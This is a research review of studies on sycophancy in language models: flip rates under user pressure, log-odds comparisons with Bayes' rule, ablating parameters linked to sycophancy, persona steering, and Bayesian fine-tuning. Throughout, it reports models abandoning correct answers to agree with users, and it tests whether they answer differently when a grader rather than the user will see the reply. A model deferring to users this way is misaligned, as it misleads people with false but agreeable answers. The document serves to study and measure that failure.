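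Giving a model written evidence does not reliably stop it from abandoning a correct answer when a user disagrees. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, asked 19 models how much confidence US climate assessments placed in particular claims. When the user said that leading scientists disagreed with the correct rating, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 53 to 4 per cent. Adding the assessment's summary of the evidence raised it to 38 per cent, and adding the experts' explanation of their confidence raised it to 59. In the Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, however, adding a description of research gaps was associated with more sycophancy. Such a description may weaken a model's prior or make the user's objection seem more credible, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these effects.

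### Size, instruction tuning and the scale of log odds

De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same size and family. On questions where both versions initially preferred the truth, tuning reduced the rate of flips to the false answer from 23.3 to 16.3 per cent. It raised the median truth margin by 10.75, but it also raised the median shift towards the false answer by 2.67. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the tuned models had much stronger priors and were somewhat easier to sway.

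But those figures depend on the scale of each model's log odds. Suppose one model has a truth margin of 2 and moves by 3 under pressure, and another has a margin of 8 and moves by 12. Both flip, and the only difference is that the second model's log odds are four times as large. The raw figures would still make the second model look much more sensitive to pressure. The tuned models' truth margins were in fact 3.9 times as spread out as the base models' margins.

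De Marez and colleagues therefore also divided each shift by the spread of the model's own truth margins. The difference in sensitivity was then too small to distinguish from zero, but the gain in truth margin was still large, at 1.10 standard deviations. In their data, instruction tuning protected models mainly by strengthening their initial preference for the truth.

Dividing by the spread prevents a direct comparison with Bayes' rule, which applies to log odds in their original units. Under that rule, a claim from a source with 80 per cent accuracy should shift every observer's log odds by 1.39, however widely they vary. Raw log odds are also unreliable, because an increase of 10.75 multiplies the odds by about 47,000, far more than the tuned models' accuracy is likely to justify. Kumaran and colleagues divided the raw scores behind Gemma's probabilities by 3.3, the value that best matched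 its confidence to its accuracy. Fitting a divisor for each model in this way would put log odds on a common scale that can still be compared with Bayes' rule.

The effect of instruction tuning also varied with model size. De Marez and colleagues measured each model's flip rate under the manipulation that affected it most. Tuning lowered this worst-case rate in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Among models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the median increase was 42 percentage points and the median decrease was 9.

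Larger models had higher truth margins. The median gain from the smallest to the largest model in a family was 7.68 for tuned models and 2.88 for base models. Sensitivity to pressure fell slightly with size in tuned models but rose slightly in base models. Flip rates alone understate the benefit of size in base models. When De Marez and colleagues divided each base model's questions into four groups by truth margin, the flip rate within each group showed no clear trend with size. Yet under pressure, the larger base model in a family favoured the truth more strongly than the smaller one in 81 per cent of paired cases.

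### Separating a rational update from deference

Many questions have no agreed answer, so nobody can tell whether a model's new answer is worse than its old one. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures sycophancy without a correct answer. Models gave probabilities in three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a given country. Each prompt included some relevant evidence, such as the country.

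They asked each question with no opinion, with the opinion of a person identified only by a first name, and with the same opinion presented as the user's own. The change between the first two versions estimates how far an opinion in general moves the model. Any further change when the opinion becomes the user's is their estimate of sycophancy, which they call the *descriptive metric* and express in log odds. The table gives the averages when the models stated a probability once. The two changes do not add up exactly to the total in every row.

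| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Changing it to the user's | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

A shift of 1.16 raises a probability of 70 per cent to 88, while a shift of 0.08 raises it to about 72. About four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's movement also occurred when the opinion belonged to a stranger. Without the third-party version of the test, a researcher would have attributed all of the movement to the user.

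The comparison is imperfect. A user may know more about the situation than a stranger, in which case a rational observer should give the user more weight. On the other hand, Atwell and colleagues suspect that mentioning only one person's opinion suggests that the user shares it. If so, the third-party version already includes some deference to the user, and the metric is too low.

Their *normative metric* measures whether someone's opinion in the prompt moves a model closer to Bayes' rule or further from it. They calculate a posterior from the model's own prior and likelihoods, then measure how much the model's typical distance from that posterior changes when the prompt includes the opinion.

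The calculated posterior accounts for the evidence but not the user's opinion. The metric therefore gives the opinion no weight, although the framework starts from the idea that an opinion can be evidence. Suppose the calculated posterior is 67 per cent, and the model answers 60 per cent without the user's opinion and 70 per cent with it. Its error falls from 7 points to 3, even if it moved only to agree with the user. Atwell and colleagues describe this case as being right for the wrong reason. To judge the response to the opinion itself, an evaluator would also have to ask the model how likely the user would be to hold that opinion under each hypothesis.

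The overall changes in error were small, ranging from a decrease of 0.032 for Mistral 7B to an increase of 0.059 for Llama 3.2 1B on a scale from 0 to 1. Atwell and colleagues report that error rose when a model had already moved too far and fell when it had not moved far enough. This follows largely from arithmetic, because they selected cases in which the user's opinion raised the probability, and raising a probability that is already too high must increase the error.

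### What Bayesian fine-tuning changed

Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B to be more consistent. In BayesSFT, the model learned to reproduce 600 of its own answers that came closest to the calculated posterior, in all three versions of the prompt. In BayesDPO, it was trained on pairs of answers to prefer the one closer to that posterior. Both methods significantly reduced the distance between the model's answers and the calculated posteriors.

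BayesSFT and BayesDPO also reduced the extra effect of the user's opinion, from 1.16 to 0.12 and 0.41 respectively. But the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66 and 0.29, so the total shift, the sum of these two effects, fell much less, to 0.78 and 0.70. When Atwell and colleagues repeated each question five times, BayesSFT increased the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77.

BayesSFT used the same target answer in all three versions, so if it had worked as intended, neither opinion would have changed the model's answer. Instead, the model's responses to strangers' opinions became more like its responses to users' opinions. The user-specific score improves when this happens, so it has to appear alongside the total. Even if the training had fully succeeded, the model would have learned to ignore opinions rather than weigh them by their reliability.

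### The same false claim from different sources

A user's claim can also be compared with the same claim from a better source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. They added a sentence to questions that a model had answered correctly. The sentence endorsed the wrong option that another model found most plausible, and they varied only who endorsed it.

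The models followed the false claim far more often when it came from a credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, than when it was the user's own belief. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. The models followed the user somewhat more often than they followed an unnamed third party. That difference may be reasonable, since the prompts presented the third party's view as something the user had heard, and second-hand reports are weaker evidence.

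Shapira and colleagues also told the models that a source was right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, and the models followed it more often as the figure rose. This is evidence that they respond to reliability, but it does not show that they respond by the right amount. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a source with 20 per cent accuracy is twice as good as guessing. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, its claim favours the option it names over any other by a likelihood ratio of 0.2/(0.8/9) = 2.25. For a source with 90 per cent accuracy, the ratio is 81.

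However, mistakes tend to fall on tempting options, and the experiment used the most tempting one. If half of a source's mistakes fall on that option, the ratios drop to 0.5 and 18. A model that gives its own answer 95 per cent and the tempting option 5 per cent should then keep its answer against the source with 90 per cent accuracy, because its odds of 19 to 1 are slightly higher than the ratio of 18. If the mistakes were spread evenly, it should switch. Two-option questions avoid this problem because a wrong source can choose only one answer.

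### Shared weights

Shapira and colleagues next looked for the parameters behind sycophancy in two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to sycophantic answers, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest, about one in ten million, to zero. On new questions with similar wording, the flip rate fell from 57 to 38 per cent in Llama and from 51 to 29 per cent in Qwen. Removing 1,000 random parameters of similar size had almost no effect.

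Although the selection used only claims by users, the models also became less responsive to reliable sources. The figures for Llama show how far a claim raised the log odds of the answer it endorsed:

| Claim | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| User corrects a wrong answer | 5.91 | 2.95 |
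| Reliable source corrects a wrong answer | 6.14 | 2.86 |

When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39 per cent of the selected parameters in Llama and 30 per cent in Qwen matched the original selection. For comparison, repeating the original selection with new examples gave overlaps of 85 and 70 per cent, and selecting for factual recall gave about 1 per cent. The two behaviours therefore share some of their parameters, but far from all.

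Shapira and colleagues conclude that reducing sycophancy can also reduce useful updating, but the size of Llama's shifts complicates this conclusion. On a four-option question, a claim from a source with 90 per cent accuracy and evenly spread mistakes should raise the log odds by log 27, or about 3.3. Before the intervention, Llama shifted by nearly twice that amount for reliable sources, and afterwards it shifted by roughly the right amount. But it still shifted almost as much for a user who offered no support. If its log odds are well calibrated, which nobody checked, the remaining fault is that it barely distinguishes between the two.

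The intervention had little effect on learning from examples. The models could still infer the meaning of arbitrary labels from a few classified texts, although that test had only 100 questions per task. So responding to a claim and learning a rule from examples may depend on different parameters, which matters for predicting sycophancy from a numeric probe.

### Sycophancy as approval-seeking

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that models learn to seek approval. People, and the automated judges trained on their ratings, tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so training for high ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that this explanation overstates the user's role, and that a model gives in mainly because it puts too much weight on any claim in its prompt.

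To test this, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models understood the difference, since they answered questions about it correctly and used it in a separate task where points depended on who received the reply. This is good evidence that the models don't tailor their answers to whoever is watching. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour didn't originate in seeking approval, because training could have produced a habit of agreeing whether or not the user will see the answer.

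De Marez and colleagues' base models provide better evidence about the origins of sycophancy. They flipped on 23 per cent of the matched cases without any post-training, so training for approval cannot be necessary for flipping. Instruction tuning also reduced flips by 9.1 percentage points after a user stated a belief and by 6.3 after an appeal to authority. If tuning had mainly taught models to please users, it should have increased flips after users' stated beliefs, or at least reduced them less than flips after appeals to authority. However, developers may have included examples that discourage sycophancy, which would hide the effect of rewarding approval.

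Some of Shapira and colleagues' results are hard to explain as updating on evidence. They tested sentences in which the user merely wanted an answer to be right, for instance because it would help an argument. A wish is not evidence that the answer is right, but it made Llama flip in 58 per cent of cases, as often as a stated belief did. Qwen flipped in 74 per cent of cases after a wish and 51 per cent after a belief. The models may be favouring answers that please the user, or treating the wish as an instruction.

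Llama distinguished wishes from arguments when prompted to consider whether the user's claims were correct. The instruction reduced flips after wishes from 58 to 4 per cent, but flips after reasons only from 90 to 79 per cent. In Qwen, it reduced flips after wishes from 74 to 42 per cent and hardly affected flips after reasons. Approval-seeking and excessive updating may therefore both contribute to sycophancy, in proportions that depend on the model and on what the user says. Removing the 1,000 parameters had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on excessive agreement with users' personal and moral views, so the evidence for a shared mechanism covers only factual claims.

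### Stubbornness or a stronger prior

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21 per cent of cases and a credible source's position in 27 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus is much less sycophantic if judged only by how often it adopted the user's position. However, its resistance also prevented useful corrections, because on half the questions the model had initially answered wrongly and both the user and the source endorsed the correct answer.

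Shapira and colleagues interpret this as evidence that sycophancy and useful updating go together. They acknowledge in a footnote that differences in confidence could produce the same pattern, since a model that is more confident in its answers will resist any contrary claim, whoever makes it. In De Marez and colleagues' terms, Opus might have larger margins.

As a rough calculation, suppose each model's log odds in favour of its own answers follow a bell curve, and Opus responds to users and credible sources as Sonnet does. If the curves differ only in their average, Sonnet's two rates imply that Opus would adopt the credible source's position in about 68 per cent of cases, but the actual figure is 27 per cent. Higher average confidence therefore can't explain the difference by itself. Opus's log odds would also have to be about 6.6 times as spread out as Sonnet's. That is a large difference,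 though De Marez and colleagues found a ratio of 3.9 between tuned and base models. Otherwise, Opus must give less extra weight to a credible source than Sonnet does.

Shapira and colleagues address the problem of confidence by comparing each model with itself. They used prompts that discouraged sycophancy and, in the open models, also added a signal to the internal activity. These interventions reduced adoption of both the user's and the credible source's positions, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the four frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. This comparison removes differences between models, but an intervention can also change how sure a model is of its initial answer. One of the prompts also included an instruction not to change an answer merely because of pushback, which a model could easily apply to professors as well as users.

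Measuring a model's log odds before and after each claim would mostly separate the strength of its prior from its responsiveness to evidence. On two-option questions, an evaluator could have the user and a third party make the same claim with the same stated accuracy, and repeat this at several levels of accuracy. The log odds without a claim give the prior, and the change per unit of the ideal change gives the weight the model puts on the evidence. Any difference between the model's responses to the user and to the equally accurate third party would measure deference to the user. *Resist, Update, Reject* recommends also including sources with a stated record of unreliability. A model can resist bare pressure and accept well-supported corrections while ignoring stated accuracy, and only claims that look well supported but come from an unreliable source would reveal this.

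## Measuring prior strength and responsiveness in stated values

Besides causing factual sycophancy, a prompt can change what a model says it values. If a prompt contains 50 earlier answers from an assistant that finds life meaningless, the model becomes more likely to say the same. An evaluator can again measure how strongly the model leaned against that view before seeing the examples and how far each one moved it.

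### A law for persona statements

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether a sum of log odds also describes this kind of change. They used five sets of 1,000 statements, each set based on a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a tendency to agree could not raise the score. Before the question, the prompt contained 0 to 128 similar questions with answers that matched the persona.

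They also shifted the model's internal activity directly, a technique called *activation steering*. They averaged the activity at one layer over answers that matched the persona and over answers that did not, and took the difference. They then added a multiple m of that difference while the model answered new questions. Their law is

log odds of the persona's answer = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

where b is the prior, a × m is the effect of steering, and the last term is the evidence from N examples. They fitted the constants a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona.

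The law predicts a sudden change in behaviour even though the log odds change gradually. Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence equals the square root of N. In the right-hand column, steering raises the log odds by 2.

| Examples | Log odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
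| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

The first 16 examples raise the log odds by 4, which brings the probability to only 12 per cent. The next 48 raise the log odds by another 4, which brings the probability to 88 per cent. Steering reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50 per cent from 36 to 16.

On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned models from 2024. The law failed under strong steering, which pushed the answers towards 50 per cent however many examples the prompt contained.

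### What the fit does not show

The data left out of each fit came from a few neighbouring steering strengths. Each fit still included every number of examples at other strengths, so the correlation mainly tests whether the effects of steering and examples add together. It provides little evidence about whether the law could predict the effect of 100 examples from the effect of 10.

A high correlation is also easy to reach when probabilities range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, because any S-shaped curve that rises in the right place will correlate strongly with them. For personas that were already likely under the model, such as one interested in science, the correlation was 0.87.

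*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares a law derived from Bayes' rule with three curves that are not derived from it. On seven Gemma and Llama models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, all four had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, as a fraction of the average probability. The Bayesian law extrapolated better than the others in small networks trained on artificial text. When the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5 per cent of the points, the Bayesian law's error on the rest was 0.049, against 0.062 for the best of the other three. Because the other curves fit existing data about as well, Arora and colleagues do not claim that language models are Bayesian.

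A good fit does not identify the mechanism either. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words produced by random walks on a grid or a ring, and fitted the same kind of curve to its next-word predictions. When they examined and altered the model's internal activity, the results suggested that it was both copying earlier word pairs and representing the layout as a whole, two mechanisms that the curve alone could not have distinguished.

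The persona data are also averages over 100 random sets of examples. If each set made the model switch abruptly, but at a different point, the average would still rise smoothly.

Yan and colleagues looked for the belief directly in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, using three personas from the same collection. They expressed the activity as a weighted average of one vector per persona. As the number of statements in the prompt expressing one persona rose from 0 to 128, the weight on that persona rose from one third to 0.95. They call this qualitative evidence because the correct posterior is unknown. If the weights were probabilities, the average likelihood ratio per statement would be only 1.03, which seems very low for statements written to express a persona. The weights may therefore show the direction of the model's belief but not its strength.

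### Evidence that grows more slowly than the examples

If the examples were independent and equally informative, an ideal observer's evidence would grow as γN. Under the persona law with the numbers above, the first example adds 1 to the evidence and the hundredth adds only 0.05.

Bigelow and colleagues take this slowdown from earlier measurements of in-context learning, which found that a model's loss on the nth example falls roughly as A/n^α. Adding up these losses over N examples gives approximately

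A × N^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

The exponent therefore summarises how language models have behaved in other experiments and does not come from Bayes' rule. A model that follows the law with α above zero departs from simple Bayesian counting.

The departure could still be reasonable if the examples overlap. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret α as diminishing returns from correlated observations. Exact copies are the clearest case. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) considers prompts with N instructions, only K of which are distinct, and its exact calculation treats them as K pieces of evidence. Persona statements are not copies, but someone who agrees that life has no purpose will probably also agree that nothing people do matters, so the second answer adds little evidence beyond the first.

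However, the simplest kind of overlap, in which every pair of Gaussian measurements has the same correlation ρ, would produce a different curve. N such measurements carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 16 measurements are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, 128 to about 17, and no number to more than 20, whereas the power law has no ceiling. To test whether a model discounts examples because they overlap, an evaluator could compare its response to 64 different statements with its response to 16 statements repeated four times. A model that responds equally to both is discounting examples by position or length, regardless of their content.

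### Whether post-training changes the prior or the learning

Post-training could make a model less likely to express a view by lowering the prior or by weakening what the model learns from each example. Arora and colleagues' law separates the two. In log odds, it is

log odds after n examples = prior log odds + n × K × log(P₁ / P₂)

P₁ is the probability of an example if the model should express the view, P₂ is its probability if the model should not, and K is how efficiently the model learns from examples. This law gives every example the same weight, unlike the persona law.

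Suppose a model's log odds start at −6 and rise by 0.5 per example, reaching even odds after 12 examples. Halving the gain per example would delay this to 24 examples, and so would lowering the prior to −12. But after 12 examples, the model that learns more slowly would have log odds of −3, a probability of about 5 per cent, while the model with the lower prior would have log odds of −6, or 0.2 per cent. An evaluator therefore needs the whole curve to tell the two changes apart.

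Arora and colleagues fitted the law to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning made unsafe behaviour less likely at the outset but did not remove the model's capacity for it. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes the prior.

Their experiments with small networks suggest that the answer depends on the training method. They trained the networks on text from five artificial sources, then trained them further to favour one. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning on text from that source strongly changed the prior but left the networks' knowledge of the sources mostly intact. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, also changed the probabilities the networks gave to examples from every source, and even lowered them for the favoured one.

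Later work found larger effects on learning. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on tasks such as predicting a person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Sorensen and colleagues suggest very strong priors and too much training on questions with a single right answer as possible causes of the lower accuracy.

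In their results for Gemma 3 12B on the World Values Survey, instruction tuning reduced accuracy only from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent, but the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual answer fell from 22 to under 2 per cent. The tuned model was right about as often but far more confident when it was wrong, a change that accuracy alone does not measure. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated two effects of post-training in small transformers with a known prior. The data moved the prior, and the training objective changed how sharp the predictions were. Sharper predictions scale up all the log odds, which can look like a stronger prior in a fitted curve.

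Post-training can also weaken a prior. In *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), post-training for reasoning and mathematics reduced reliance on word frequency in 12 of the 13 models.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give the best evidence that training on values can change more than a prior. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama-3.1 model and a Gemma-4 model towards one side of six cultural differences, such as individualism against collectivism. The questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side. Early in supervised fine-tuning, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they became less able to answer from the opposite side when prompted to.

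An extreme prior could explain why a model trained towards individualism ignores an instruction to answer as a collectivist, but not why the models also lost the ability to recognise the collectivist answer, since the recognition questions are not about the model's own preference. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama model only to recognise the two sides. Its success at recognising them and at following instructions rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while it mostly kept its trained preference. So the preference and the response to the prompt can change separately. However, the recognition questions used similar wording to the instructions, so some of the recovery may come from practice with that wording. An instruction also differs from a series of examples, and the experiment did not measure learning from examples.

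### How context shifts moral choices

Unlike the persona experiments, which change the examples, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) changes the question. The researchers gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which the model could break a moral rule to prevent some harm. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The researchers then rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with the decision-maker's family.

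Most of these changes made the models between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The models that were stricter at the start shifted about as much as the others. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that sensitivity to context is independent of a model's initial preference.

That conclusion depends on the scale, because equal shifts in log odds are unequal in percentage points. Adding 0.5 to the log odds moves an observer from 50 to 62 per cent, but moves a stricter observer only from 10 to 15 per cent. If all the models shifted by the same number of percentage points, the stricter ones would therefore have responded more strongly in log odds. The comparison uses each model's average over many dilemmas, so it cannot show which scale describes the individual choices.

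The experiment also lacks a control that adds morally irrelevant details of similar length, so some of the shift could come from adding text of any kind. The researchers did, however, average over several question formats and both orders of the answers.

### Why a Bayesian standard is harder to apply

For many moral questions, people disagree on the answer, and no later observation will reveal it. An evaluator therefore has no agreed likelihood ratio for a detail such as "the hostage is your sister".

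People's judgments are an imperfect substitute, because even a perfect match would show only that a model resembles the people surveyed. Sauter and Schirmer asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted their judgments most when the victims were family, by 12 points on average, whereas most models shifted most when the prompt spelled out the benefits. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, the highest rate of any model, but the correlations between its shifts and theirs were only 0.28 to 0.50. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance.

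A more basic difficulty is that context can change what is right as well as what is believed. Suppose someone will smuggle an illegal medicine if its expected benefit, the chance that it works multiplied by the value of a cure, exceeds a threshold of 6. With a 50 per cent chance and a value of 10, the expected benefit is 5, so the person obeys the law. Evidence that raises the chance to 90 per cent raises the expected benefit to 9, and the person smuggles the medicine. If the patient is instead the person's own child and a cure is worth 20, the expected benefit is 10 even at a 50 per cent chance, and the person also smuggles it. Only the first change in the choice is an update on evidence about the medicine. Bayes' rule does not determine whether a cure for one's own child should count double.

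The right amount of sensitivity also depends on what a model is for. Sauter and Schirmer describe three positions: models should decline to answer moral dilemmas, apply rules consistently however someone frames the case, or weigh details as people do. A shift of 10 points could be a fault if models should apply rules consistently, but too small if they should weigh details as people do.

A similar distinction applies to the persona results. A particular persona produced the earlier answers, so a model can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which one it was. If the model then answers as that persona, it may have inferred which role the prompt calls for without changing how it would judge a real decision.

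An evaluator can still test the factual part of a moral choice by varying the stated chance that the medicine works. Asking the model for its own estimate of that chance, as well as its decision, would show whether it has updated its belief. If the model smuggles the medicine for a stranger only when the chance is above 60 per cent, but for its own child when the chance is above 30 per cent, the difference between the thresholds measures how much more it values its child's cure.

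## Training a model to update and checking what carries over

To test whether solving urn problems and resisting sycophancy depend on one skill, researchers can train a model to update well on a synthetic task and measure its sycophancy before and after. This is more direct than comparing different models, because the model's size and original training stay the same. A correlation across models would not show a shared skill, since a large model may do better than a small one at both simply by being better at most things.

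If sycophancy falls, the model may have learned to weigh evidence, or it may have become less willing to change any answer. If sycophancy stays the same, it may depend on a different skill, or the training may have been too narrow. Akata and colleagues suspected that training was too narrow when supervised training on smooth functions did not help with rough ones.

### Learning a traveller's preferences

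Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained models to infer a simulated user's flight preferences (*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026). In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. Each flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price are represented by numbers between 0 and 1. The user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplies each number by its weight, and chooses the flight with the highest total. A weight of −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

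The ideal Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 sets of weights as equally probable. The simulated users never make mistakes, so a set has a likelihood of 1 if it would lead to the user's choice and 0 if it would not. Each choice therefore eliminates some sets and leaves the others equally probable. The assistant averages the remaining weights and recommends the flight that scores highest under that average.

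With only duration and price, there are 24 possible users. Suppose the first round offers these flights:

| Flight | Duration | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 h 15 min (0.5) | $190 (0.1) |
| B | 4 h 24 min (0.2) | $640 (0.6) |
| C | 18 h 3 min (0.9) | $370 (0.3) |

The user picks B. Weights of −1 for duration and −0.5 for price fit this choice, because B then scores highest, at −0.50, against −0.55 for A and −1.05 for C. Weights of −1 and −1 don't fit, because a user with those weights would have picked A. Nine of the 24 sets fit, and their average weights are −0.61 for duration and 0.44 for price. The assistant now predicts that the user prefers short, expensive flights, because its prior doesn't include the fact that most people would rather pay less.

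In the second round, flight D takes 2 h 27 min and costs $280, flight E takes 10 h 15 min and costs $910, and flight F takes 16 h 6 min and costs $190. The assistant recommends E, which is the best choice under five of the nine remaining sets of weights. If the user picks D, four sets remain, with average weights of −0.88 for duration and 0 for price.

Qiu and colleagues compared two sets of training answers. In *oracle teaching*, the model learns to give the user's true choice, which is D in the second round, although the evidence so far slightly favours E. In *Bayesian teaching*, it learns to give the ideal assistant's guess, which in that round is E and is wrong.

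### What carried over to other tasks

They trained three open models on 6,240 conversations of each kind. They then tested the models on new flights, on hotels described by four features, and on a shopping task that used text descriptions of real products. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the user's choice after five rounds.

| Model | Task | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
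| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | Flights | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| | Hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| | Shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | Flights | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| | Hotels | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| | Shopping | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flights | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| | Hotels | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| | Shopping | 43 | 66 | 69 |

On the flight task, random guessing would score 33 per cent and the ideal assistant scores 81 per cent. Before training, the models hardly improved between the first round and the fifth.

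The hotel task has almost the same structure as the flight task, so the shopping results are better evidence of transfer. Part of the shopping gain also appeared with oracle teaching, which suggests that the models learned to use feedback in this kind of conversation. For Gemma, oracle teaching accounts for 7 of the 19 points gained, and the ideal assistant's way of handling uncertainty accounts for the other 12. For Qwen, oracle teaching accounts for 23 of the 26 points.

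Qiu and colleagues used Gemma to rule out two simpler explanations for the advantage of Bayesian teaching. One was that the ideal assistant is often wrong in early rounds, and occasional wrong answers might prevent a model from overfitting. But when they made 40 per cent of the oracle's answers wrong at random, Gemma's accuracy on flights was only 45 per cent. The other was that the advantage depended on the assistant's prior matching the simulated users exactly. But assistants with two less suitable priors still trained Gemma to 71 and 66 per cent accuracy.

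These results do not show how this training would affect sycophancy, because in all three tasks the user is the authority on the right answer. A model that had only learned to trust the user would do well on flights, hotels and shopping, and could become more sycophantic. Qiu and colleagues also tested simulated users who sometimes chose a flight they did not prefer. When this happened between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, the trained Gemma model predicted choices better than the ideal assistant, which can rule out the user's true preferences after a single such choice. That is encouraging, but an inconsistent choice of flight is very different from a false claim about the world.

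### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker

A model could learn to imitate the ideal assistant without forming beliefs about the user. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues checked whether this had happened in Qiu and colleagues' trained models, mainly the Gemma versions. They set four requirements: the model should act like the ideal assistant, represent its beliefs, use those beliefs, and compute its choice from them as the assistant does.

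The measure for the first requirement, *Bayes accuracy*, is how often a model's recommendation matched the ideal assistant's, whether or not the user agreed. It was 0.84 after Bayesian teaching and 0.69 after oracle teaching. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires when preferences are fixed.

For the second, they trained simple linear formulas, called *probes*, to predict the assistant's beliefs about each preference from the model's internal activity. The probes began to work around layers 15 to 25 of 42. The divergence between their predictions and the assistant's beliefs would be 0 for a perfect match and about 0.66 for a guess that gives every weight the same probability. The lowest divergence was 0.25 after Bayesian teaching and 0.40 after oracle teaching. The probes recovered almost nothing from the untrained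 model.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the third test altered the model's beliefs. For example, to make the model believe that the user likes long flights, the researchers averaged its activity over the 500 conversations in which the assistant was most convinced of this. They then blended that average into the model's activity in a new conversation, across eight layers and 33 tokens. The altered belief should change the recommendation in some cases but not in others. The score averages the success rates in the two cases, so a model that never changes its answer gets 0.5. The model trained by Bayesian teaching scored 0.77 and the one trained by oracle teaching scored 0.52. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

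The researchers also transplanted beliefs between the two models. The Bayesian-taught model's beliefs raised the oracle-taught model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse transplant lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. If the models differed only in the quality of their beliefs, the first transplant should have raised the score to 0.77, so they probably also differ in how they use their beliefs. However, the researchers chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayesian-taught model, which may have put the oracle-taught model at a disadvantage.

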